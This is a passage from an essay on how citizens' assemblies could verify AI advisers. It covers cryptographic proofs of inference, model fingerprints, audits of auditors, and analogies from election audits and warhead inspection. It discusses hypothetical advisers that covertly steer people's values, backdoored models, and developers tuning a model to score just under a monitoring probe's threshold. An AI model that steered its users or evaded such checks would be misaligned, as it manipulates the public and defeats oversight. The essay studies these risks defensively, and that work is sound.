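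Spot checks need much less computation than full proofs and don't require a modified model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals only a sample. This takes milliseconds for Llama 2 7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies spot checks to a model's normal arithmetic, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model. Someone who wants to steer people may only need to change a few words, and Song says the settings don't protect against small changes to the text.

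### Whom people still have to trust

Users of attested hardware have to trust the chip's vendor. The risks Song lists are the vendor's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and leaks through side channels such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several vendors. A false result would then require all the chips to fail, but a single compromised chip could expose the model's weights. In Google's pilot, the secure environment was a Google Cloud product, so the evaluators presumably relied on the company they were testing for part of their protection.

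With zero-knowledge proofs, people have to trust whoever wrote the software instead of the auditor. Anthropic wrote a slow proof checker in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments, and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which gives the same kind of reassurance as Wheeler's separately built compilers. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match, and that specialists still have to compare them by hand. Users also need a proof checker from somebody other than the developer, because a dishonest developer's app could show a green tick whether or not the proof was valid.

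Even a perfect proof shows only that a specific program, run on weights with a specific fingerprint, produced a specific number. If the program is a probe that has learned to detect play-acting instead of steering, proving that it ran correctly doesn't change what it measures. Nobody can prove mathematically that a score of 0.03 means "no intent to steer", because no accepted formula defines intent in terms of activations. The developer could also have run the same test privately many times and retrained the model until it passed before putting it into the enclave.

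Proofs and enclaves mainly strengthen the last two of the six links in the chain of reliance described earlier, which are the developer who supplies the model and the copy that gives the advice. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of holding, raising those two to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance that the whole chain holds only from about 74 to about 81 per cent. The remaining risk lies with the readers, the report, the auditor and the tool.

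### An adviser updated a week after its audit

Suppose auditors clear an adviser on 1 March and publish a fingerprint beginning 7f3a. A week later, the developer retrains it slightly to correct some factual errors, and the new fingerprint begins c21e. The two strings don't show whether the developer changed one weight or all of them. But if each reply comes with an attestation or a proof, an assembly member's checking program can detect from the first reply that the model is not the audited one.

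*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as feasible with current methods. One use Anthropic foresees for its own system, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), is letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer.

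The assembly could keep using the old version, or have the auditors examine the new one. If the tests are already in an enclave, repeating them might take only hours. Rechecking the probe would be harder, because the auditors trained it on the old activations and would have to measure its error rates again. The developer could also try to prove that the update used only the training data it declared. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. At four minutes a step, 2,000 steps would take more than five days. The assembly would then know which data went into the update, but not whether that data made the adviser more manipulative.

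Each update makes an old verdict less reliable, though not worthless. After a clean verdict from an auditor with a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the assembly in the earlier example was 87 per cent sure that the adviser was sincere. Suppose each weekly update has a 2 per cent chance of turning a sincere adviser into a steering one, and never does the reverse. One update lowers the assembly's confidence to 85 per cent. A year of weekly updates without a new audit lowers it to 0.87 × 0.98⁵², or about 30 per cent.

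A developer could also leave the weights alone and add a hidden instruction to favour one answer. A fingerprint of the weights would still match, so the fingerprint has to cover the instructions too. Song includes hidden instructions in the model's published identity, so the public could confirm that they haven't changed, though only the auditors could read them. But an adviser that remembers earlier conversations or searches the web also receives text that nobody could have fingerprinted in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after every major change and continuous automatic monitoring between reviews, which could catch some of that text's effects.

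### The German ruling on voting computers

Someone who relies on a cryptographic proof instead of an auditor usually can't follow the proof either. Germany has had to decide whether elections can depend on checks that most voters can't follow. In the federal election of 2005, 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). Two complaints led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), which held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and "without special expert knowledge", and that a printed summary of the machine's result was not enough.

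The judges gave two reasons that matter for AI advisers. The first was that falsifying a traditional election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas errors or fraud in software "can be recognised only with difficulty" (quoted in EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*). The second, as NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* reports, was how far the effects of a single fault or fraud can reach. A hidden instruction in a popular adviser could likewise reach millions of people at once, each of whom would see only ordinary-looking advice.

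The comparison is limited because the rule applies to public elections, and the judges allowed exceptions where other constitutional interests justify them. A voter can't escape a wrong result, whereas someone who asks an AI for advice can ignore it. This difference shrinks when an assembly uses the advice to decide for everybody. If such an assembly had to meet the German standard for every step that shapes its decision, it couldn't rely on probes, because nobody can check a probe without expertise.

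The ruling requires only that any citizen be able to check the count. A suspicious voter can go to a polling station and watch, and officials who know this have a reason to be careful even when nobody comes. Very few people could check a cryptographic proof themselves, though a political party or a newspaper could hire someone who can. That is much better than depending on a single auditor, but people without such allies would still have to take the auditor's word.

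### Recounting votes

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) propose a standard for voting machines that doesn't require anyone to trust their software. They call a system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Suppose a machine prints each vote on paper, and the voter checks the paper before it goes into a box. The software may still miscount, but people can discover the error by counting the paper votes.

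In a risk-limiting audit, a method the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, officials must examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it doesn't, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest possible chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner, whatever went wrong with the machines.

Say the machines report that Anna beat Ben by 60 to 40 per cent, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In one version of the method, the officials start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (60 divided by 50) for every ballot they draw for Anna, and by 0.8 (40 divided by 50) for every ballot for Ben. They can stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If they have drawn 90 ballots for Anna and 60 for Ben, the number is

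1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

so 150 ballots are enough, even if ten million people voted. A closer race needs a larger sample. At 52 to 48 per cent, the officials would have to draw about 3,800 ballots on average.

The method works because, if Anna and Ben had tied, the number would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower it by a fifth, so on average it would stay the same. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If Anna had lost, the number's chance of growing twentyfold would be even smaller.

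No comparable recount exists for an AI adviser. A paper ballot is the vote itself, any citizen can read it, and it can be counted by hand without the machine. An intention to steer leaves no such record. Any explanation the adviser gives of its motives comes from the system under suspicion, and auditors who read its activations need a tool that citizens can't check. The *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, from the US standards institute NIST, cites a draft voting standard that defines an audit as verifying that records from different processes agree, but with an adviser there may be no second record to compare.

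The guarantee in the election example also covers more than a probe's does. The 5 per cent limit holds against any fault or fraud in the machines, as long as the paper ballots are complete and the draw is random. A probe's error rate holds only for models like those in the test, and repeating the test won't show how often the probe misses advisers unlike them.

### What a lay body could check

Ordinary people can count how often auditors were right on cases with known answers, even though they can't check an adviser's intentions themselves. A lay body, perhaps a few dozen citizens chosen by lot as for a jury, could supervise the count. Brundage and colleagues propose that philanthropists, insurers and companies pay for public assessments of auditors. They also want an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The lay body could work alongside it and ask for results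 in a form the public can follow.

Checking auditors without taking their word would begin with commissioning outside specialists to create tests that include both models with planted flaws and some harmless ones. The specialists can publish a hash of the answer sheet before the auditors start, so that they can show later that nobody altered the answers. They should add a long random string to the sheet before hashing it, because otherwise auditors could hash every possible combination of answers until they found a match.

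The members could then use the arithmetic of the election audit. To get good evidence that an auditor finds more than half of the planted flaws, they start at 1, multiply by 1.8 for each flaw found and by 0.2 for each flaw missed, and stop if the result reaches 20. An auditor whose true success rate is 50 per cent or lower has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor passes by finding six flaws in a row, since 1.8⁶ is about 34, or by finding eight and missing one. The members also need a similar count of false alarms on the harmless models.

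Anyone with a calculator could repeat the arithmetic in public. The members would still rely on specialists to plant realistic flaws, but they could commission tests from two rival teams and publish the models afterwards so that others could check whether the flaws were real. Passing would show that an auditor is skilled, but not that the auditor is honest, unless somebody had secretly mixed the test models in with real ones.

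The public could also judge auditors by predictions they record in advance. Before an adviser is released, auditors could state how likely it is that a later study will find people's opinions shifting by more than five points after a week of using it. After the study, the lay body can square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if a shift that large occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An auditor who said 10 per cent would score 0.01 if the shift didn't occur and 0.81 if it did. The lay body should choose the questions, since auditors might otherwise predict only what is obvious. No study will settle a prediction about intent, but if auditors often misjudge an adviser's effects on people, the public has a reason to doubt their other judgements too.

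The members could also check the auditors' declared interests, which Goldman and Anderson both count among the things outsiders can use to judge experts. The members would need no knowledge of AI to compare the auditors' list of payments and past employers with company records and ask about gaps.

Auditors who disagree with their team's verdict should be able to publish a dissent, as judges do in many courts. Lay readers can then see what the disagreement is about and whether the majority answered it, even if they can't tell which side is right. A unanimous report is reassuring only if dissent was possible, so the lay body should ask each team member separately whether anyone discouraged them from disagreeing.

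The lay body could send every team the same questions about what it did not examine, including whether it tested advice in languages other than English. Citizens can compare the answers with how they plan to use the adviser. If an assembly works in Hindi and the auditors tested only English, its members can see the problem without understanding activations.

### Whether public checks make auditors worse

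In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that making experts answerable to the public can damage their work. Experts often have reasons that only people with the same training can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to everyone else, they may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or do only what they can justify publicly and stop using the sensitivity that made them experts. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, but argues that it does so by making experts work as if someone who doesn't understand the job were watching them.

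This could plausibly happen to auditors. An experienced auditor may feel that an adviser's answers about digital minds are subtly off without being able to say why. If the lay body judges auditors only by how many planted flaws they find, she has a reason to ignore the feeling and practise finding planted flaws. Developers could make this worse by choosing the auditor with the highest score, even when the difference is due to luck.

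Scoring auditors on sealed answers partly avoids Nguyen's objection, because auditors don't have to explain anything. A flaw counts as found whether the auditor used a method no layperson understands or followed a hunch. The objection applies more strongly to demands that auditors justify each step in plain language. It also still applies if the planted flaws differ from what a real adviser would do, since auditors could improve at finding planted flaws while perhaps getting worse at inspecting real advisers.

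The earlier formula gives a rough limit on how much distortion is acceptable. Suppose that without public checks an auditor has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised and misses 10 per cent of steering advisers. A clean verdict then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 3.4. Suppose that public checks, together with disclosed interests and protected dissents, cut the chance of compromise to 5 per cent but distract honest auditors, so that they miss more. A clean verdict is still stronger evidence than before as long as the miss rate stays below about 24 per cent. If auditors are already very unlikely to be corrupt, the checks bring much less benefit, and even a small loss of skill could outweigh it.

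A lay body can reduce the distortion by using scores as a minimum standard instead of a ranking, and by frequently changing the kinds of planted flaws. It could also let auditors record a concern they can't yet explain. Other specialists could examine the concern in private, while the public sees only that it exists and whether anyone has resolved it.

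## What changes when humanity's values are at stake

Scoring auditors on planted flaws assumes that people agree on what counts as a flaw. With most products they do. Everyone wants a car's brakes to stop it, and if an inspector passes bad ones, a crash will probably reveal the mistake. But people disagree about what counts as a flaw in an adviser that helps humanity decide what to value, and if auditors pass a flawed one, there may be no obvious failure to reveal their mistake.

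### Why moral advice is harder to audit than a product

Whether an adviser is steering people depends on which means of persuasion they would reject, and people disagree about that. Suppose an adviser answers a question about digital minds with a story told by one that is about to be deleted. Someone who thinks feelings help us see what matters may find the story as legitimate as a photograph of a famine, while someone who thinks moral judgement should be detached may call it manipulation. An auditor who trains a probe to detect steering has to label that conversation one way or the other. Thousands of such labels add up to a theory of how people ought to change their minds, and anyone who trusts the auditor's finding that an adviser isn't steering people is also relying on that theory.

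*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a narrower standard that would hold AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is easier to apply because nobody has to work out what the AI believes or intends. But it doesn't cover an adviser that steers people with true statements. It isn't neutral either, since some strict versions would stop an AI from taking a confident position on whether God exists.

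In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests catching misleading selections of true statements by checking whether an article leaves its readers with false beliefs about matters that have a known answer, such as official statistics. Auditors could test an adviser the same way. Shulman adds that moral disputes often contain factual claims. For example, people once defended barring women from professions by saying that women didn't want to enter them. The test could therefore expose some moral steering, but it couldn't expose an adviser that leaves users with accurate factual beliefs while giving liberty too little weight.

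Moral mistakes may also never be discovered. If an adviser succeeds in steering people's values, they will tend to approve of the result, because they will judge it by their new values. For example, a society that came to believe that digital minds that don't complain have no interests would probably remember the change as progress.

Shulman proposes looking for rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers. Researchers would train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the deception failed. They could also give an AI only the data available in 1900 and see whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. An AI that passed such tests would deserve more trust on philosophical questions than one that hadn't. But a capable adviser could pass these tests and still slant its advice on questions where people can't check its reasoning.

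The public here is all of humanity, and nobody can opt out of the decision. Shulman thinks most voters couldn't interpret a model's weights, so each faction needs people it trusts among those who build, train or audit the model. Such people are scarce. If twelve political and religious traditions each wanted three specialists of their own, one AI adviser would need 36 specialists, six times as many as METR has placed at Anthropic.

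The auditors would also have to stay honest for a very long time. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody captures an auditing body, gaining control of its verdicts. The chance that it is still honest after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and after 300 years it is about 5 per cent. Halving the yearly risk raises the 300-year figure only to 22 per cent. But if outsiders have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering a capture and reversing it, the body will be honest about 91 per cent of the time in the long run, even at the original risk. For a reflection that lasts for centuries, being able to replace corrupt auditors therefore matters more than finding incorruptible ones.

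Auditors will probably consult AI during those years, perhaps even about what counts as manipulation. Evans and colleagues describe how an error could become permanent if politically sympathetic judges make a flawed ruling about what is true, and later judges rely on AI systems that repeat the error and that the same body has certified as truthful. Evans and colleagues recommend that certifying bodies not rely heavily on precedent. Auditors of an adviser could also keep the definition of steering that people wrote before they began using the adviser, and be required to justify every later change in public.

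### How rival countries inspect a warhead

Arms-control researchers have studied a similar problem of inspection between parties that distrust each other. If a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors want proof that the objects it hands over are real warheads. The country can't let them look inside, because they would learn how to build one.

One solution is an information barrier, which takes a secret measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and displays only "pass" or "fail". *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, describes one they have been developing since 2007. It measures the gamma radiation from a piece of plutonium and checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold, without revealing the exact ratio.

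An inspector might suspect that the device always displays "pass", and the host might suspect that it leaks secrets. The UK and Norway therefore designed it together and built it from cheap, standard parts. They wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one in a low-level language, to find out which was easier to check. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports a first field test of two prototypes in June 2009. The device later measured real plutonium in Scotland, but in 2015 it was still a research tool.

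Inspectors need more than a trustworthy device. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site that stood in for a foreign one. Their hosts withheld the building plans and described the facility so ambiguously that the inspectors misunderstood its purpose. The inspectors also couldn't learn how the warhead containers were made, so they couldn't judge whether seals would hold or whether the host could fool a detector. These problems arose even though the two countries are allies and both wanted the exercise to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants could easily lose confidence in the process.

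Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trusting another state from being confident that one would notice if it cheated. Two states can have high confidence of this kind even if they distrust each other completely. Opposed moral factions would need an audit to give them the same confidence, since they are unlikely ever to trust each other's motives.

Random choice can increase that confidence. The host usually keeps the measuring device between inspections and could tamper with it. Suppose the host must supply ten devices that are meant to be identical, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors use it for the measurement. If it has tampered with more than one, the inspectors will take at least one of them apart, and will find the tampering if they can recognise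 it.

### A proof that reveals nothing about the warhead

Information barriers still measure the secret, and somebody has to check that they don't leak it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston look for a way to avoid recording the secret. They explain the idea with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him what that number is.

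1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles, to confirm that each pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

Bob sees only the sum of the bag and a random number he doesn't know, so he learns almost nothing about the bag. If Alice's bags differ, she can hide this by preparing one pair of buckets that differ by the same amount in the opposite direction, but she avoids detection only if Bob happens to leave that pair unopened.

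The three researchers' later paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applies the idea to neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead onto a grid of detectors, and fewer neutrons get through where the warhead is denser. The counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the picture's negative. If the target is 5,000 counts everywhere, and 1,800 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at a certain spot, the host preloads 3,200 there. After the measurement, every spot shows about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image.

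The host might offer a fake that lets 2,600 neutrons through at that spot. With the ordinary preload, the detector would show 5,800. The host could prepare a special grid for the fake with 2,400 counts at that spot, but the inspector randomly assigns the two grids to the fake and a genuine reference warhead. If the special grid goes to the reference, the detector shows 4,200 for the reference and 5,800 for the fake, which exposes the fraud. A cheating host escapes detection through one round half the time and through five rounds about 3 per cent of the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

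In the team's early simulations, the method detected when 800 grams of plutonium were missing or had been replaced with lead. According to Cosmos, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, have since shown that they can compare objects this way without revealing sensitive information.

### What an AI audit can borrow from warhead inspection

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. They point out that it proves only that two objects are alike. If the host presents only empty containers, they will all match. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they know is real, perhaps taken from a deployed missile. No adviser is known to be sincere, so none can serve as the reference. Comparing two advisers could show that people in Delhi and Brasília are using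 the same one, but a cryptographic fingerprint does that more easily. Even then, both cities might be getting the same slanted advice.

An information barrier needs a property that both sides accept, though it doesn't need a reference object. Rivals agree on what plutonium-239 is and how to recognise it. With an adviser, the device would display "pass" when a probe score fell below some number, but the factions would disagree about what the score meant. Glaser and colleagues also warn that once both sides agree on a threshold, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. A developer who knew the threshold could train an adviser to score just below it.

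Joint design carries over well from warheads to AI advisers. Rival factions could write the test program together and publish it, and a sealed processor could run it without showing any of them the weights. Random choice should work even better than it does for warheads, because a computer can repeat a test thousands of times, while each neutron measurement may take up to several hours. Just before the assembly uses the developer's servers, the factions could draw lots to choose which ones to inspect.

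Warhead inspection also has to convince countries that weren't there. In cryptography, Bob can't use his exchange with Alice to convince anyone else, because the two could have staged it. Marleau and colleagues note that third parties to an arms treaty may want proof that the host and the inspector aren't colluding. Most of humanity would be a third party to the audit of a global adviser. If China and the United States jointly cleared one, people in Nigeria or Brazil might wonder whether the two had agreed to share its influence. Some delegates at a British-Norwegian workshop in 2011 thought non-nuclear states would need to take part in warhead inspections for the results to be credible internationally. Similarly, countries without an AI industry should have their own people at the draw and the tests.

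### Who should certify an adviser

Shulman proposes that each side verify an adviser for itself. Computer scientists on the left and on the right could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use inspection tools to find what it believes. He expects their models to give the same answers, just as geologists of every religion agree about plate tectonics. A voter who couldn't follow the method would still see that her side's experts had reached the same result as their opponents.

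Auditing an AI adviser's internals is a good answer for factual disputes, provided the tools improve enough. It is weaker for values, because accurate prediction doesn't determine what anyone should want. Two factions could train their models honestly and still get advisers that disagree about the moral status of digital minds. Shulman also expects some people to want an AI that treats their creed as beyond question, as long as it comes with a respectable explanation.

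He also accepts that self-verification favours whoever has the stronger AI. A group with weaker AI can't train an equally good adviser, and no one can yet rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model start serving someone else's interests. He suggests that the weaker side use its own models to cross-examine the stronger side's adviser, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. That would help with proofs and evidence, but less with arguments that rest on moral intuition.

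Evans and colleagues would rely more on shared institutions. Certifiers would examine a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements. Other organisations could try to provoke released systems into saying false things and publish the results. The researchers worry that these institutions could be captured, and they compare the worst outcome to George Orwell's Ministry of Truth. A captured certifier could demand "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor one claim at a time. As a safeguard, they would let an AI express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the adjudicator would probably consider the opinion false.

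They think the harm would be limited because the rules would apply to AI and not to human speech. That limit would protect less in a society that did most of its moral thinking with AI. People could legally defend a view that no certified adviser would explain, but few others might hear a good case for it.

A sceptic could object to certifiers even if nobody captures them. If ten developers offer advisers with different moral leanings and the certifiers refuse eight, the other two will shape the debate. A small group of people with similar training could gain power over humanity's reflection while sincerely applying its own idea of what counts as manipulation. Because the certifiers would also use the advisers they approved, their own views could drift, even if they meant well. Shulman imagines a similar case in which Iran's ruling clerics notice that some AI systems weaken faith and others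 strengthen it, require the second kind for everyone including themselves, and become steadily more extreme.

But abolishing certifiers would leave this power with the developers, who already choose what each adviser is like. The objection applies mainly to the power to refuse an adviser. A body that publishes its findings and lets people use any adviser they like has far less control over the debate. An assembly that makes binding decisions may still want to exclude some advisers, in which case its members should make that choice themselves.

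### Six safeguards and what is wrong with them

**Auditors nominated by opposed groups.** Shulman observes that bodies supervising American elections have members from both parties, because a referee from one party wouldn't satisfy the other. Partisan auditors can be informative because people know which way they lean. Suppose an adviser favours a conclusion, and auditors nominated by that conclusion's supporters clear 98 per cent of sincere advisers and 50 per cent of steering ones, while auditors nominated by its opponents clear 60 and 10 per cent. A clean verdict from the supporters' auditors then roughly doubles the odds that the adviser is sincere, while one from the opponents' auditors multiplies them by 6. An adverse verdict divides the odds by 25 if it comes from the supporters' auditors, but only by 2.25 if it comes from the opponents'.

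The main objection is that certification could become polarized. Each group might believe only its own nominees and keep its own list of approved advisers, creating, in Shulman's phrase, a "war of factional fact checkers". An assembly can reduce this danger by having all the teams examine the same adviser and answer each other's evidence. It also has to decide which groups may make nominations, and small or new moral movements will probably be left out.

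**Using several advisers from different developers** can bring up considerations that a single adviser would leave out. Evans and colleagues suggest something similar for AI systems that judge truthfulness. They expect many of the systems' individual biases to cancel out if different developers build them independently. But systems from different developers may have learned from much the same text, and would then share errors. When advisers disagree, people may follow the one that flatters them. Auditing five advisers also costs about five times as much as auditing one.

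**Verdicts that expire.** A fingerprint shows when an adviser has changed, but not when inspectors have learned to detect something new or when the public has changed its mind about what counts as steering. A fixed expiry date would force everyone to look again, but if an inspection takes twenty working days and a verdict lasts three months, auditors will spend almost a third of their time on that adviser. A group that dislikes the adviser could also stall the next inspection until the old verdict ran out. Stalling would achieve less if verdicts expired only for irreversible decisions.

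Certifying the adviser could be kept separate from deciding the moral question. The assembly would define which kinds of influence it accepts, and the auditors would report whether the adviser uses any others, but they would have no vote on the question itself. Auditors would still have to interpret the definition, and might do so in a way that favours their own views. To check for this, the assembly could compare how often they clear advisers on each side of a dispute. If they cleared 18 of 20 advisers that favoured one side and 9 of 20 that favoured the other, they should have to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since one side's developers may have built manipulative advisers more often.

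**Deliberating without AI.** Members could debate without the adviser for some months and then vote again. If the adviser's influence fades as quickly as AI persuasion did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conclusion that depended on constant persuasion would lose support. Or the assembly could choose half its members by lot to deliberate without the adviser from the start, and compare the two halves' conclusions. The difference would show how much the adviser moved people, but not whether it did so by fair means. People also make mistakes without AI, as Aristotle did about slavery. A ban on AI advice would also be hard to enforce, and members who secretly broke it would argue better than those who obeyed.

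**Delaying irreversible choices.** Waiting gives people time to improve the tools and discover steering. But people who prefer the status quo can always raise another doubt, and some delays do permanent harm. One reason Shulman gives for opposing an early, voluntary pause in AI development is that the least worried developers would carry on and gain influence over the rest. He is much more sympathetic to a binding agreement among the great powers. A delay for moral deliberation would also have to bind everyone, or the least careful group would make the irreversible choice alone.

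### Two clean verdicts and one dissent

Suppose a world assembly has banned digital minds designed never to complain about their work, and must decide whether to lift the ban permanently. Its adviser recommends lifting it. Supporters, opponents and undecided members each nominate an auditing team. The partisan teams have the clearance rates given above. Like the auditor in earlier examples, the undecided members' team clears 95 per cent of sincere advisers and 14.5 per cent of steering ones. Two teams clear the adviser and one reports steering. If the assembly starts at even odds and the teams' errors are independent, its conclusion should depend heavily on which team dissents.

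| Team that dissents | Factor by which the three verdicts change the odds of sincerity | Probability that the adviser is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' team | 5.7 | 85 per cent |
| Supporters' team | 1.6 | 61 per cent |
| Undecided members' team | 0.69 | 41 per cent |

If the opponents' team dissents, the assembly still has a 15 per cent chance of being steered into a permanent decision. Suppose a mistake would be a thousand times as bad as a year's delay, and a steering adviser would always cause one. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 150 chance of preventing the mistake, so the assembly keeps the ban for another year. A trial period without the ban would be a poor compromise, because people would create minds during it, and deleting them afterwards might wrong them.

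The members next ask what the dissenting team found. The team reports that the adviser mentioned one objection, that such minds couldn't tell anyone if they suffered, in 61 of 100 test conversations with people who already supported the ban, but in only 4 of 100 with undecided people. The other two teams repeat the test and get similar numbers. But they think the adviser was just answering the questions people asked, and undecided people rarely asked about suffering.

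The teams agree about what the adviser does, so the assembly has to decide whether an adviser may leave out a major objection because nobody asked about it. Each side will be tempted to vote for whichever rule helps it. The assembly can make this harder by requiring a two-thirds majority and applying the rule to every adviser, including those that favour the ban. Suppose it decides that advisers must always raise the main objections to their conclusions.

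The developer changes the adviser's instructions to comply, so all three verdicts no longer apply and the teams start their audits again. Meanwhile, the members spend a month debating the neglected objection without AI. If support for lifting the ban among undecided members falls from 58 to 41 per cent, the omission probably mattered, though skilful human opponents might have caused some of the fall. If support hardly changes, the assembly has less reason to worry about that omission, but the new audits could still find another problem.

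Opponents of lifting the ban could keep it forever by responding to every new audit with another complaint. To prevent this, the assembly could set a date for the final vote and announce at the start that it will extend the delay only for evidence that nobody had when the first year began.
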